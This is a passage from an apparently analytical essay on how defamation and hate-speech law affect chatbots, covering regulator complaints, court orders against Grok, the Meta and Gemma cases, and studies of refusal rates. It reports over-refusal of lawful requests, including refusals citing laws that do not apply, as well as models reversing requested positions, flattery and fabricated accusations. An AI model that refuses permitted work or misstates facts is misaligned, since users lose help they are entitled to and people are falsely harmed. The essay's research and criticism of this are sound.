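Holmen would have struggled to sue for defamation because he had asked the question himself, and the complaint identifies no one else who read the answer. Under the GDPR, he can ask for a correction without showing that anyone else read or believed the story, or that OpenAI was careless. This helps private people who find a false answer early.

noyb argues that OpenAI's own warnings amount to an admission, since a company that tells users its answers may not reflect real people is conceding that it can't meet the accuracy rule. That goes too far. The rule demands reasonable steps, not perfect answers, and a warning could be one of those steps. The stronger argument is that a warning corrects nothing, and that OpenAI had by then received a specific complaint.

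The complaint asks Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model until it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also suggests a fine and asks the authority to restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation. Deleting a stored conversation is easy, but fine-tuning is an awkward remedy for such a private person, because training the model on his real biography would give it more personal information about him. The best output would be a statement that ChatGPT has no reliable information about him.

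OpenAI may already have solved most of the practical problem by adding web search. In March 2025, heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reported that ChatGPT no longer called the man a murderer. The complaint says only that a repeat might now be less likely. An answer written without a search could still be false, and noyb notes that the original conversation remained available.

noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing, and the last step it logged was in June 2025. The Irish regulator has taken over as lead authority. noyb had tried to avoid this by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly employed sales staff and had no real control over the model.

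An earlier complaint, about a wrong date of birth, took the same path. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, though it could block certain prompts. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority did not consider itself solely responsible and that the case reached a complaints unit in Ireland in January 2025. The case was still pending that December. A complaint to a regulator spares Keller the expense of a lawsuit, but it can take longer than going to court, where Campact got its injunction within weeks.

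### Blocking posts in Türkiye

In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts on X for insulting the country's president, which is a crime in Türkiye. The order did not block the chatbot itself, so users in Türkiye could still ask Grok questions. xAI was deleting posts that same week because of the "MechaHitler" scandal, so it is hard to tell what, if anything, the company did in response to the order.

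Hiding a post is technically simple because the platform needs only the post's address, and nobody has to decide whether a paraphrase has the same meaning. The order also does not affect Grok's other posts. But it does not change the model either, so Turkish courts have had to block one post after another.

A narrow order can still be unjustified, because proportionality depends on whether the state had a good reason to block anything as well as on how much it blocked. Turkish courts have blocked allegations about officials on grounds of public order, and some of those allegations may be true. An order on those grounds doesn't depend on whether the post is false, whereas in Hamburg xAI could have defended Grok's statement by proving it true.

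The unenforced September 2025 order against Grok's whole account would have hidden harmless replies along with the offending ones. The mere threat of such a broad order may make a developer more willing to comply with narrower ones.

### When a ban is proportionate

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day in one country, and ten of the answers repeat the accusation against Keller. A ban stops all ten, along with the other 999,990 answers. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 100 harmless answers still lets through one false accusation a day, but it affects other users far less. A court would need very strong reasons to choose the ban over the filter because of a single false claim.

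The balance changes when the harm is severe and comes from a feature that the developer can switch off. In March 2026, a Dutch court combined a targeted order with a conditional ban. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that tracks media law, the court prohibited the use of Grok to undress Dutch residents in pictures without their consent or to create child sexual abuse material. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it for these purposes. The penalty is €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million. The company would reach the cap after 100 days, and a rich company could choose to pay it rather than comply.

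The defendants also had to confirm in writing how they had complied, so the claimant, Offlimits, did not have to find every breach itself. Its lawyer told Tech Policy Press (*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*) that the companies must withdraw the undressing function in every country, not only the Netherlands. A worldwide ban makes sense for a picture of a Dutch resident, which harms her wherever the user is. It would be much harder to defend for insults to the Turkish president, which are lawful in many other countries.

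The Dutch case depended on whether the companies had made it impossible to generate the images. A developer can come close to that by removing image editing, and the chatbot remains useful without it. Developers have no comparable way to remove false statements about Campact while keeping the true ones. If a court banned Grok until it could never repeat the claim, the ban might last forever. A fairer condition would be a test that xAI could pass, such as having Grok answer 30,000 varied questions in several languages without making the false claim, and a limit on how many accurate answers about Campact its filter may block.

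## How legal exposure changes model behaviour

The Hamburg court told xAI exactly which claim about Campact to stop spreading. Usually there is no court order, and a developer decides for itself how much caution its legal exposure justifies. Its lawyers can describe the risk, but the chatbot's answers don't change until other people create training examples, instructions or filters to address it.

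### From the legal department to the model

If a developer's lawyers worry that its chatbot invents criminal convictions for people, the easiest document for them to change is the usage policy, which sets rules for users. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, compared eight developers' policies as they stood in May and June 2025. Anthropic prohibited users from creating and spreading "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity or person", which covers most defamation as well as false statements that harm nobody's reputation. On hate speech, Mistral AI listed the characteristics it protects, such as religion and caste, DeepSeek banned anything "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar", and xAI had no rule.

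DeepSeek's wording covers far more than Germany's section 130, which does not make vulgarity a crime. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also found that none of the companies explained what legitimate aim its hate-speech rules served, so outsiders can't tell whether legal concerns prompted them. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), at least six developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, tell users not to break local law. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta pays into.

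A usage policy gives the developer a reason to suspend an account and, in court, an argument that the user misused the product, but it doesn't change the model. OpenAI also publishes a model specification, which describes how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post by thezvi, lists the main rules of the February 2025 version, including that the model should comply with applicable laws, not produce illegal content, and avoid hateful content directed at protected groups.

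The first rule leaves open whose law applies to the output that called a religious minority vermin, which is probably criminal in Germany and lawful in Texas. The second rule covers the output in both places, so the question doesn't need an answer. OpenAI may have had German law in mind when it wrote that rule, or it may just not want its product to call people vermin. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes three goals behind the specification: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". OpenAI adds that these goals are not direct instructions to the model. OpenAI therefore considers its legal position when it writes the rules, but the model learns only the rules.

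To train the model, staff write example answers and score the model's attempts. For Keller, they might write a reply explaining that the chatbot found no reliable record of a conviction, and give low scores to accusations without a source. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose the instructions they give raters. Those instructions matter because the model is trained on the scores, not on the lawyers' memo. If raters also mark down answers about a minister's real conviction, perhaps because checking them takes time, the model may learn to avoid discussing crime and named people altogether.

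Training can also fail to make a model follow a clear rule. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the company's specification prohibits this. Developers can change a model's standing instructions more quickly than its training, but doing so carries the risks that Grok's July 2025 posts showed.

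German law doesn't readily supply a definition of illegal hate speech that an output filter can apply. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition on detecting criminal speech in German, describes current systems as only partly able to respect the thresholds in national law. Training data is also scarce. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) notes that German courts publish only about 1% of their decisions. It mentions a dataset of 10,278 German tweets labelled for general toxicity and for specific offences, including section 130. An earlier benchmark on that section used just 150 cases. A developer whose filter can't distinguish a crude insult from incitement will probably block both, since missing the incitement is the worse mistake.

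A developer can also apply a rule in one country only. In *Our approach to localization*, OpenAI promises to tell users whenever it omits content for legal reasons and what type of information it left out. It allows local versions to differ in language or tone but not in the balance of facts. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly commits the company to being open about significant changes "due to local laws". When certain names stopped ChatGPT in 2024, users saw only an error message, which would not have met this standard.

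Where a developer puts a restriction determines how widely it applies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, observe that a filter on a company's own service affects only that service, whereas a restriction learned in training is carried into every copy of the model, including those that other people download and modify. A developer that trains its model to comply with Germany's ban on Holocaust denial therefore also changes the model for users in Texas.

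If none of these measures is quick or reliable enough, the developer can withdraw the product. Google withdrew one of its models in 2025 after a complaint. Meta had responded very differently to a similar complaint a few months earlier.

### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware in late April 2025 over its AI's claim that he had taken part in the Capitol riot (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). The parties settled about four months later, according to Lambert, so no court decided whether Meta was liable. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that, under the settlement, Starbuck would work as a consultant with Meta's Product Policy team to combat political bias in its AI models and reduce the risk of hallucinations. He would not say whether Meta had paid him, according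 to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles*.

The settlement shows that a defamation claimant can gain a say in how a developer designs its product, which a court would be very unlikely to order. It is much weaker evidence that the lawsuit changed the product, because the effort Starbuck joined was already under way when he sued. Meta had announced that it wanted to remove bias from its models and have them explain both sides of contentious issues. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues date that announcement to 5 April 2025, more than three weeks before the lawsuit. Meta also reported that its new model, Llama 4, refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for the previous version.

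Starbuck's advisory role also doesn't fit the original problem well. He had complained that Meta's AI made up a fact about him, and a model with no political bias could still do that to anyone, whatever their politics. The part of the agreement about hallucinations is closer to his complaint. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of false accusations by Meta's AI before and after the settlement, so it is impossible to tell whether his advice reduced them. Meta may also have wanted better relations with conservatives for reasons mostly unrelated to its chances in court.

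### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

Gemma is the Google model behind most of the outputs in Starbuck's later suit against Google. Developers could try it in AI Studio, a Google website for testing models. Someone there asked whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape. According to TechCrunch's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, Gemma generated an answer saying that during a state senate campaign in 1987 a state trooper had made allegations against her involving prescription drugs and non-consensual acts. Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive that none of this was true and that her campaign was in 1998. The answer included links to news articles, which Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* calls bogus.

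Senator Marsha Blackburn published her letter on Friday 31 October 2025, and hours later Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Whitwam found the company vague about its reasons. Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had not intended. *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), from Blackburn's office, presents the removal as a response to her letter.

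The timing makes it very likely that the letter triggered the withdrawal, or at least determined its date. It is less clear whether Google was worried about defamation law. Blackburn called the output defamation, but as a public figure she would have to prove actual malice, and a senator can cause a company trouble without going to court. By Starbuck's account, his lawyers had already sent Google two letters that summer, and Gemma stayed on the site for more than two months after the second. Google may have found a senator's letter more alarming than a lawyer's. The complaints could also have had a combined effect, since Blackburn mentioned Starbuck's case in hers, according to the radio station WTMA.

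Removing Gemma from a public website reduces the number of people who see its false accusations, and therefore Google's legal exposure, but it does not make the model more accurate. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, and Google had released it as an open model, so copies exist outside the company's control. A developer who builds a product on Gemma could get the same answer about Blackburn.

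### How often chatbots refuse lawful requests

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also measured what chatbots refuse. Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, they gave eight models the same 64 requests on contentious subjects, such as reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and the origin of Covid-19. They asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 requests and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, but not an answer that fulfilled it and added counterarguments. The table shows the share of requests that each model fulfilled. The last column shows results from a smaller test in February 2024 of older models from three of the same companies.

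| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | Same company in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
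| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

The study excluded requests for illegal content or anything that could trigger legal liability, so every refusal in the table is arguably an over-refusal. Western models explained every position but often declined to promote one. Since an abstract argument and a Facebook post can make the same lawful points, this difference suggests that companies worry about appearing to take part in a campaign.

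Refusals fell between the two tests, while legal exposure probably rose. Starbuck and Wolf River Electric both sued in 2025, although OpenAI also won the suit Mark Walters had brought against it. If fear of liability were the main influence on answers to contentious political requests, refusals should have risen. But a company could become more relaxed about such requests while becoming more cautious about accusations against named people, and these tests would not detect the second change.

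The test has other limits. The team chose the subjects itself, wrote only in English and submitted each request once, although a model may answer the same request differently each time. The think tank campaigns for free speech, which doesn't affect the counting but may have affected the choice of questions.

In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro chose their questions more systematically. They sampled 50 headlines from 30 American news sources in June 2025 and had AI models turn them into 264 questions. They then asked four models to answer each question both yes and no, and to write a social media post for each side. None of the four refused anything, so a test that counted only explicit refusals would have missed the failures that did occur. When asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 argued "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a post arguing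 "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 13%.

GPT-4o also did the sorting, and it agreed with human coders 89% of the time. Some of the reversals may therefore be sorting mistakes, especially where the reversal rate is close to the 11% disagreement rate. Sorting mistakes probably don't explain all of them, because Gemini's reversal rate was only 2–3% when measured the same way. The subjects of the reversed posts aren't clear evidence of a legal cause either. GPT-4o most often reversed posts that argued against free-speech principles, and such posts are lawful and unlikely to get anybody sued.

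Refusal rates also depend heavily on what researchers ask. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5 between July and September 2025, whereas GPT-5 failed to fulfil 20% of the think tank's requests at about the same time. The difference probably comes from the mix of requests and from what each team counted as a refusal, so a company and its critics could accurately cite very different rates for the same model.

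None of these tests asked about the criminal records of private people, so they reveal little about Keller's problem.

### Refusals by country and language

The Oversight Board ran a larger test in March 2026. Its researchers asked ten models from six companies for political material about ten countries and territories. Five of the places actively punish criticism of their leaders or government (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Each request concerned an office, a named leader, an institution or the government in general, and the researchers repeated it five times. They collected 13,524 responses and trained software to recognise refusals. The software's classifications matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

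The models refused 14% of requests for a protest flyer or satirical limerick about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, as expected with only ten places.

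The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones, while GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash complied with every request.

The researchers sent all requests from Australia, where the flyers would be lawful, and most of the computers were in the United States. Gemini 3 Pro still responded that it could not violate Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which protect the king from insult. An Australian who wants to protest outside the Thai embassy could get less help because of a law that doesn't apply to her.

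Legal context made no significant difference when the researchers asked for opinions, which the models declined to give 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive places. It also made little difference to requests for satire or arguments endorsing violence against leaders, with the models refusing 94% of those about permissive places and 92% of those about restrictive ones. But Gemini 3 Flash justified violence against the authorities in 46% of its answers, citing ideas such as a right to revolution, and Grok 4 Fast wrote violent satire 35% of the time. Publishing some of these texts could be a crime in Europe. But they are about rulers, so they don't show how often a model would call a religious minority vermin.

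A legal context can also change a model's behaviour more in one language than in another. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court or law firm can run on its own computers. The researchers asked about violence, sex and other sensitive subjects, with and without a preamble that placed the request in the context of a supreme court. The preamble raised the number of refusals by Apertus from 8 to 125 in French, but only from 10 to 19 in German. Llama 3.1 became far more cautious in both languages, and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing either way.

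A court has better reasons than most users to discuss violent crime, so a model that responded to actual legal risk should have become more willing to help. Llama and Apertus seem instead to have reacted to the presence of legal language. Adding a stern paragraph about the law to a chatbot's system prompt might likewise increase refusals without improving the chatbot's judgment about what is illegal.

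*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an audit of how chatbots handle elections, also found major inconsistencies between languages, which is another reason to test safeguards in other languages as well as English.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

German criminal law gives developers a reason to make chatbots refuse to call a minority vermin. But advertisers also don't want to appear next to hatred, app stores can remove an app that produces such text, newspapers would report it, and many of the developer's own staff would find it repugnant. All these pressures favour the same refusal, so we can learn almost nothing from the refusal about which of them mattered.

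OpenAI's phrase "license to operate" covers both legal and public pressure, because a company can lose its freedom to operate through a court order, a new statute or public anger. The company may not distinguish between these threats. If the legal, policy and communications teams all object to an output, nobody needs to record whose objection was decisive.

The Oversight Board warns that the models' own explanations are unreliable, and its examples support this. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a protest flyer about Saudi Arabia's crown prince, saying it could not criticise any specific political leader, but then wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro's remark about lèse-majesté is only slightly better evidence, because the model could have learned from news reports that criticising the Thai king is dangerous, without Google giving it a rule.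 If so, a speech law influenced the model through its training text rather than through Google's legal exposure.

Several results are hard to explain if developers simply refuse what might get them into legal trouble. Turkish courts have blocked Grok's posts for insulting the president, yet Grok 4 Fast refused none of the critical flyers and limericks, and Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers about President Erdoğan. The Oversight Board tested the models without the cloud providers' optional filters and did not test the Grok account on X, so xAI may be more careful on X. Taiwan protects political speech, but the models refused more requests about it than about any other permissive place. They probably treat Taiwan as a sensitive topic because of its dispute with China.

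Differences between models from the same company are just as hard to explain by legal exposure. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models analyse international political conflicts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 21.1% of requests outright, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B refused 0.7%. OpenAI released both models for anyone to download, so its legal exposure was presumably much the same for each. Most of the gap must therefore come from training, and OpenAI may not have intended it.

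Law may still affect what chatbots say. In the cases of the Munich publishers and Brian Hood, lawyers complained about a specific output, and it later changed. The evidence that law causes chatbots' general caution on political subjects is much weaker.

### Tests that could isolate the effect of law

Comparing companies from different countries provides only weak evidence of how law affects model behaviour. Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese models with four American ones. They measured how much more often the Chinese models refused political requests, after allowing for the difference on similarly harmful requests that weren't political. The gap was 18.4 percentage points, but about 24% of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produced a gap at least that large. When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap became −0.9 points. Liu and colleagues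 say their study can't separate the effect of national law from differences in training text and company policy, and a larger sample would not solve this problem.

The second method is better. It uses 216 political requests in matched sets that differ only in the city names and the word for the government, so the same request concerns China, another country or an invented place. Any difference in a model's refusals must then come from the place. The results show that the Chinese models are more cautious about China, but not whether a regulation, a worried manager or the training text made them so.

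English and American law generally don't allow anyone to sue for defaming the dead, so researchers could test the effect of defamation law by asking a chatbot about misconduct by pairs of similarly well-known people, one living and one recently dead. If the chatbot hedged only about the living, defamation law would be a plausible reason. If it treated both alike, the developer was probably responding to something else, such as a general wish to be accurate. Privacy would complicate the result, because people also tend to be more discreet about the living for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

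Researchers could also send the same request to the same product from Berlin and from Dallas. The company's ethics and global reputation are the same in both places, so different responses would point towards local law or local business considerations. Matching responses would be harder to interpret. A developer may apply German law everywhere because one rule is cheaper than two, and the law would then affect the responses in both cities without causing a difference between them. The Oversight Board did not vary the user's location, so its results can't show whether local law has an effect.

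The most convincing evidence would come from measuring a product repeatedly before and after a legal event, and comparing it with a product the event didn't affect. Suppose researchers had searched for thousands of small German businesses every week since early 2026, in German and in English. After the Munich ruling, false accusations in AI Overviews might have fallen from 40 to 10 per 10,000 searches in German, and from 40 to 30 in English. The drop in English is roughly what would have happened without the ruling, perhaps because Google improved its model. The estimated effect of the ruling is the difference between the two changes, (10 − 40) − (30 − 40) = −20 per 10,000 searches. If Google had corrected its system worldwide in response to the ruling, this method would underestimate the effect.

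*Longitudinal Monitoring* shows that regular testing of this kind is feasible, but nobody appears to have published a before-and-after study of a defamation or hate-speech ruling against a chatbot. It may be too late to do one for the Munich decision, unless someone was already saving the overviews. ChatGPT's new duties under the DSA start in January 2027, so researchers could begin testing it now, together with chatbots that the Commission hasn't designated. OpenAI is probably preparing already, so a study that started in January could miss some of the change.

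Company records could provide better, more direct evidence of cause than any refusal rate. The documents Google must disclose in Starbuck's suit might include the discussions that preceded Gemma's removal, such as an email in which a lawyer asked for the withdrawal and explained why. But lawyers' advice is usually confidential, and Google could well refuse to hand it over.

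## Whether legal exposure serves safety or distorts it

When Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, it stopped visitors to that site from getting false accusations from the model, but also from getting any other answers. Whether that made the world safer depends on what a safe chatbot should do.

A chatbot's answers should be truthful and calibrated, so that about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. It should not help anyone do serious harm, such as building a weapon. Its developer should be able to control it reliably, so that a fault stays fixed. It should also be useful, because a chatbot that never answers does no harm but helps no one. Defamation law mostly encourages truthfulness, but in doing so it can make a chatbot less useful.

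### When it pays to answer

Suppose a developer earns *b* when its chatbot gives a true answer, loses *L* when the answer is false, and gets nothing when the chatbot stays silent. If the chatbot's confidence is *p*, answering is worth *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *L*. This is positive only if *p* exceeds *L*/(*L* + *b*). With *b* = 1 and *L* = 9, the developer wants the chatbot to answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

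Society may prefer a lower threshold. If it gains 10 from a true answer and loses 9 from a false one, the right threshold is 9/19, or about 47%. At 70% confidence, an answer gives society an average gain of 4.3 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 9) but gives the developer an average loss of 2 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9). The developer prefers silence because it bears all of the harm and receives a tenth of the benefit.

Newspapers have the same problem. They can't charge readers for the full value of a story, because rivals repeat it and the whole public benefits if it deters corruption (Bar-Gill and Hamdani, 2002, *Optimal Liability for Libel*). *Negative liability* (2009) notes that the law makes people pay for the harm they cause but has no general rule that pays them for the benefits they create.

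The gap is probably large when a voter asks about a minister. It is much smaller when a landlord asks about Anna Keller, because the landlord gets most of the benefit and may pay for the chatbot. If a true answer about her is worth only 1 in total, counting everyone who benefits, 90% is the right threshold for society too.

The developer's threshold also depends on how often victims actually recover their losses. The table keeps *b* at 1 and the harm at 9.

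| What happens after a false answer | Expected cost to the developer (*L*) | Developer answers above |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim recovers in full | 9 | 90% |
| One victim in ten recovers | 0.9 | 47% |
| One victim in 100 recovers | 0.09 | 8% |
| A disclaimer defeats every claim | 0 | 0% |

If one victim in ten recovers damages, the developer's threshold matches society's, but only by coincidence. If a disclaimer is a complete defence, the developer gains from every guess, however unlikely it is to be true.

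The scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues is based on the same formula. They write that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. Courts do estimate harm case by case, but years later, and they don't credit the developer for the chatbot's true answers.

The model also assumes that a chatbot can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading language models 4,326 factual questions and told them how the scoring worked. The language models abstained more often when the penalty for errors was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A developer facing an *L* of 9 can't reach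 the right threshold just by telling its chatbot about the risk. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that language models also reproduce familiar misconceptions, so their errors may not be random guesses. A chatbot could be confident about a rumour just because many people have repeated it.

### Checking as well as answering

A developer can also check an answer before giving it. Bar-Gill and Hamdani imagine a newspaper with a tip, 70% likely to be true, about a politician's affair. A $10,000 investigation has a 60% chance of finding solid information, and a $20,000 investigation has an 80% chance. If an investigation is worthwhile, the extra $10,000 is justified when a true story is worth more than about $238,000 to society. The newspaper earns less than that from the story, so it tends to check too little. It also tends to publish too little if it has to pay for all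 the harm. Bar-Gill and Hamdani show that no single level of damages corrects both mistakes.

The same conflict appears in the chatbot example. Suppose the chatbot is 70% confident, and a completely reliable check costs 0.5. The check raises the answer's value to society from 4.3 to 6.5. When the penalty *L* is 0.9, the developer skips the check, because an unchecked answer earns it 0.43 and a checked one only 0.2. When *L* is 9, an unchecked answer would lose the developer 2, so it runs the check. But if no check is available, the higher penalty leads the developer to withhold an answer that would be worth 4.3 to society.

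Damages should therefore be high where checking is worthwhile. For those cases, Bar-Gill and Hamdani propose damages equal to the social benefit of a true story, not to the harm of a false one. Where checking isn't worthwhile, they would set damages low if the expected benefit is greater than the harm, and high if the harm is greater. A judge would struggle to estimate the social benefit of a true answer about a minister, but could more easily ask whether the developer had a simple way to check it, as LG München I did when it observed that Google could have compared the AI Overview with its sources.

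### The argument that liability helps alignment

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that US courts should make them responsible. One reason to agree is that victims deserve compensation. A more ambitious reason is that liability could help with alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. That argument has four premises:

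1. Legal exposure is large enough to affect what developers do.
2. Developers respond by improving the model, not just by avoiding the subject.
3. The improvement reduces the harm that people suffer.
4. The controls that developers build are useful for other safety work.

Liability could still compensate Keller if one of these were false, but it would do less to make chatbots safer in general.

### Whether the exposure is large enough

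One objection is that hardly anybody sues, and no court has yet awarded defamation damages against a chatbot developer. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) calls liability a "specter" in that case, and Google may never have to pay.

Rare lawsuits can still justify cheap precautions. Suppose a chatbot makes 12,000 false accusations a year and one of them leads to a case that costs $1 million in damages and legal fees, an average of $83 per accusation. A recheck that catches one invented accusation in every 2,000 answers about misconduct saves the developer about four cents per answer. It is therefore worth buying at one cent per answer, but the same $1 million would be a poor reason to delay a major new model.

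Developers also face pressure from other lawsuits. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Florida has sued OpenAI, that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled claims, and that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. These cases are not about reputation, so they give developers little reason to stop chatbots from inventing criminal convictions.

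Developers also have to guess how large *L* is. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that courts took over a decade to define the liability of search engines, and predicts a similarly long process for language models. Until then, companies may act as if *L* were as high as 9 or as low as zero, depending on how much they fear liability.

### Improvement or avoidance

Developers have cheaper ways to reduce their legal exposure than improving the model. They can add a warning, block a name, as OpenAI did with Brian Hood's, or withdraw the product. The objection is serious because none of these makes the model more truthful.

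But better methods exist, and a penalty for errors makes them more attractive. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple one: the model writes two independent answers, compares them, and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the approximate results as shares of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, without and with the method | Wrong, without and with the method |
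|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method lowers every model's score on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. On one such test, OpenAI's o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini by answering 20.6% of questions correctly against 16.0%, but it also answers 76.8% wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. A developer that has to pay for wrong answers would rank GPT-5-mini higher. It would also have a reason to adopt the method, at least for accusations, where the extra computation is easiest to justify.

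This shows that liability could lead to improvement, but there is little evidence that it has. One result suggests avoidance instead. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that, when asked to repeat passages from Wikipedia, GPT-5 gave legal reasons for refusing, such as defamation or copyright, far more often than GPT-4. The researchers doubt that Wikipedia's text exposes companies to significant liability. Whatever caused these refusals, they don't protect Keller, whose conviction never appeared in Wikipedia.

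### Fewer false statements, more readily believed

Even if legal exposure does improve what chatbots say, it might reduce harm less than it seems to. Arbel and Mungan (2019), in *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law*, argue that strict defamation law prevents some falsehoods but makes people more likely to believe those that remain, because they assume that speakers who risk punishment are careful. Testimony under threat of perjury is more convincing than gossip for the same reason.

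Suppose a stricter law cuts false accusations from 1,000 a month to 800, while the share that readers believe rises from 50% to 70%. The number of believed accusations rises from 500 to 560. If the law instead cuts false accusations to 200, the number believed falls even if readers believe every one. The objection is therefore strongest against small improvements. Anyone still falsely accused is worse off in both cases, because more people believe the accusation.

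Arbel and Mungan wrote about human speakers, and their argument doesn't require audiences to know the law. With chatbots, trust probably depends more on how often the answers have been right than on the developer's legal position. If so, any method that makes chatbots more accurate also has the side effect of raising trust, and it would be odd to oppose accuracy for that reason. The better response is to calibrate chatbots to make clear which of their claims are doubtful, so that readers have a reason to distrust those claims without distrusting all of them.

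### What carries over to other safety work

Some of the work on false accusations should also help outside defamation. A model that abstains when its two answers about Keller conflict can do the same with a drug dose. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

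The skills needed to obey a court order may also be useful for safety work. A developer that wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model faces much the same problems as xAI does in keeping Grok from repeating its claim about Campact. Developers learn almost nothing about solving these problems by blocking a list of names.

The argument that legal exposure serves safety is weakest for requests to help with serious harm. Correct instructions for making a poison are true, so a more truthful model is no safer here and could be more dangerous. Filters for illegal hate speech are more relevant because they have to assess meaning and purpose. But they only inspect text, and a model working as an agent can also do harm through its actions.

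### Reasons not to look

If a developer tests its chatbot on thousands of real names, it may discover that the chatbot calls Keller a fraudster. That result could later help her prove that the developer knew what the chatbot was saying about her. A developer that never ran the test can truthfully say it didn't know.

American law has created this incentive before. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a court held that an online service was not liable for a newsletter it had not reviewed. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), another court held that a bulletin board operator could be liable for a user's post about a brokerage firm because it exercised some editorial control. Perry and Zarsky explain that together these decisions discouraged services from moderating at all, and that industry pressure quickly led to Section 230. They add that at least some of the statements about the firm later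 turned out to be true.

Chatbot developers have less to gain from not knowing about problems with their chatbots, because a court may treat a failure to test as careless in itself, and the DSA requires designated services to look for problems. Ignorance helps developers more when a public figure sues, because the public figure must prove actual malice.

Starbuck's case against Google relies partly on Gemini's statement that its falsehoods came from deliberate bias, and Calvert asks what happens when a chatbot "rats out its maker". If courts give such statements much weight, developers will have a related incentive to train chatbots never to admit faults. Users would then lose accurate admissions too, such as "I had no source for what I told you about Keller". Courts can avoid this by giving almost no weight to a chatbot's account of its developer's motives.

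### True answers that nobody gets

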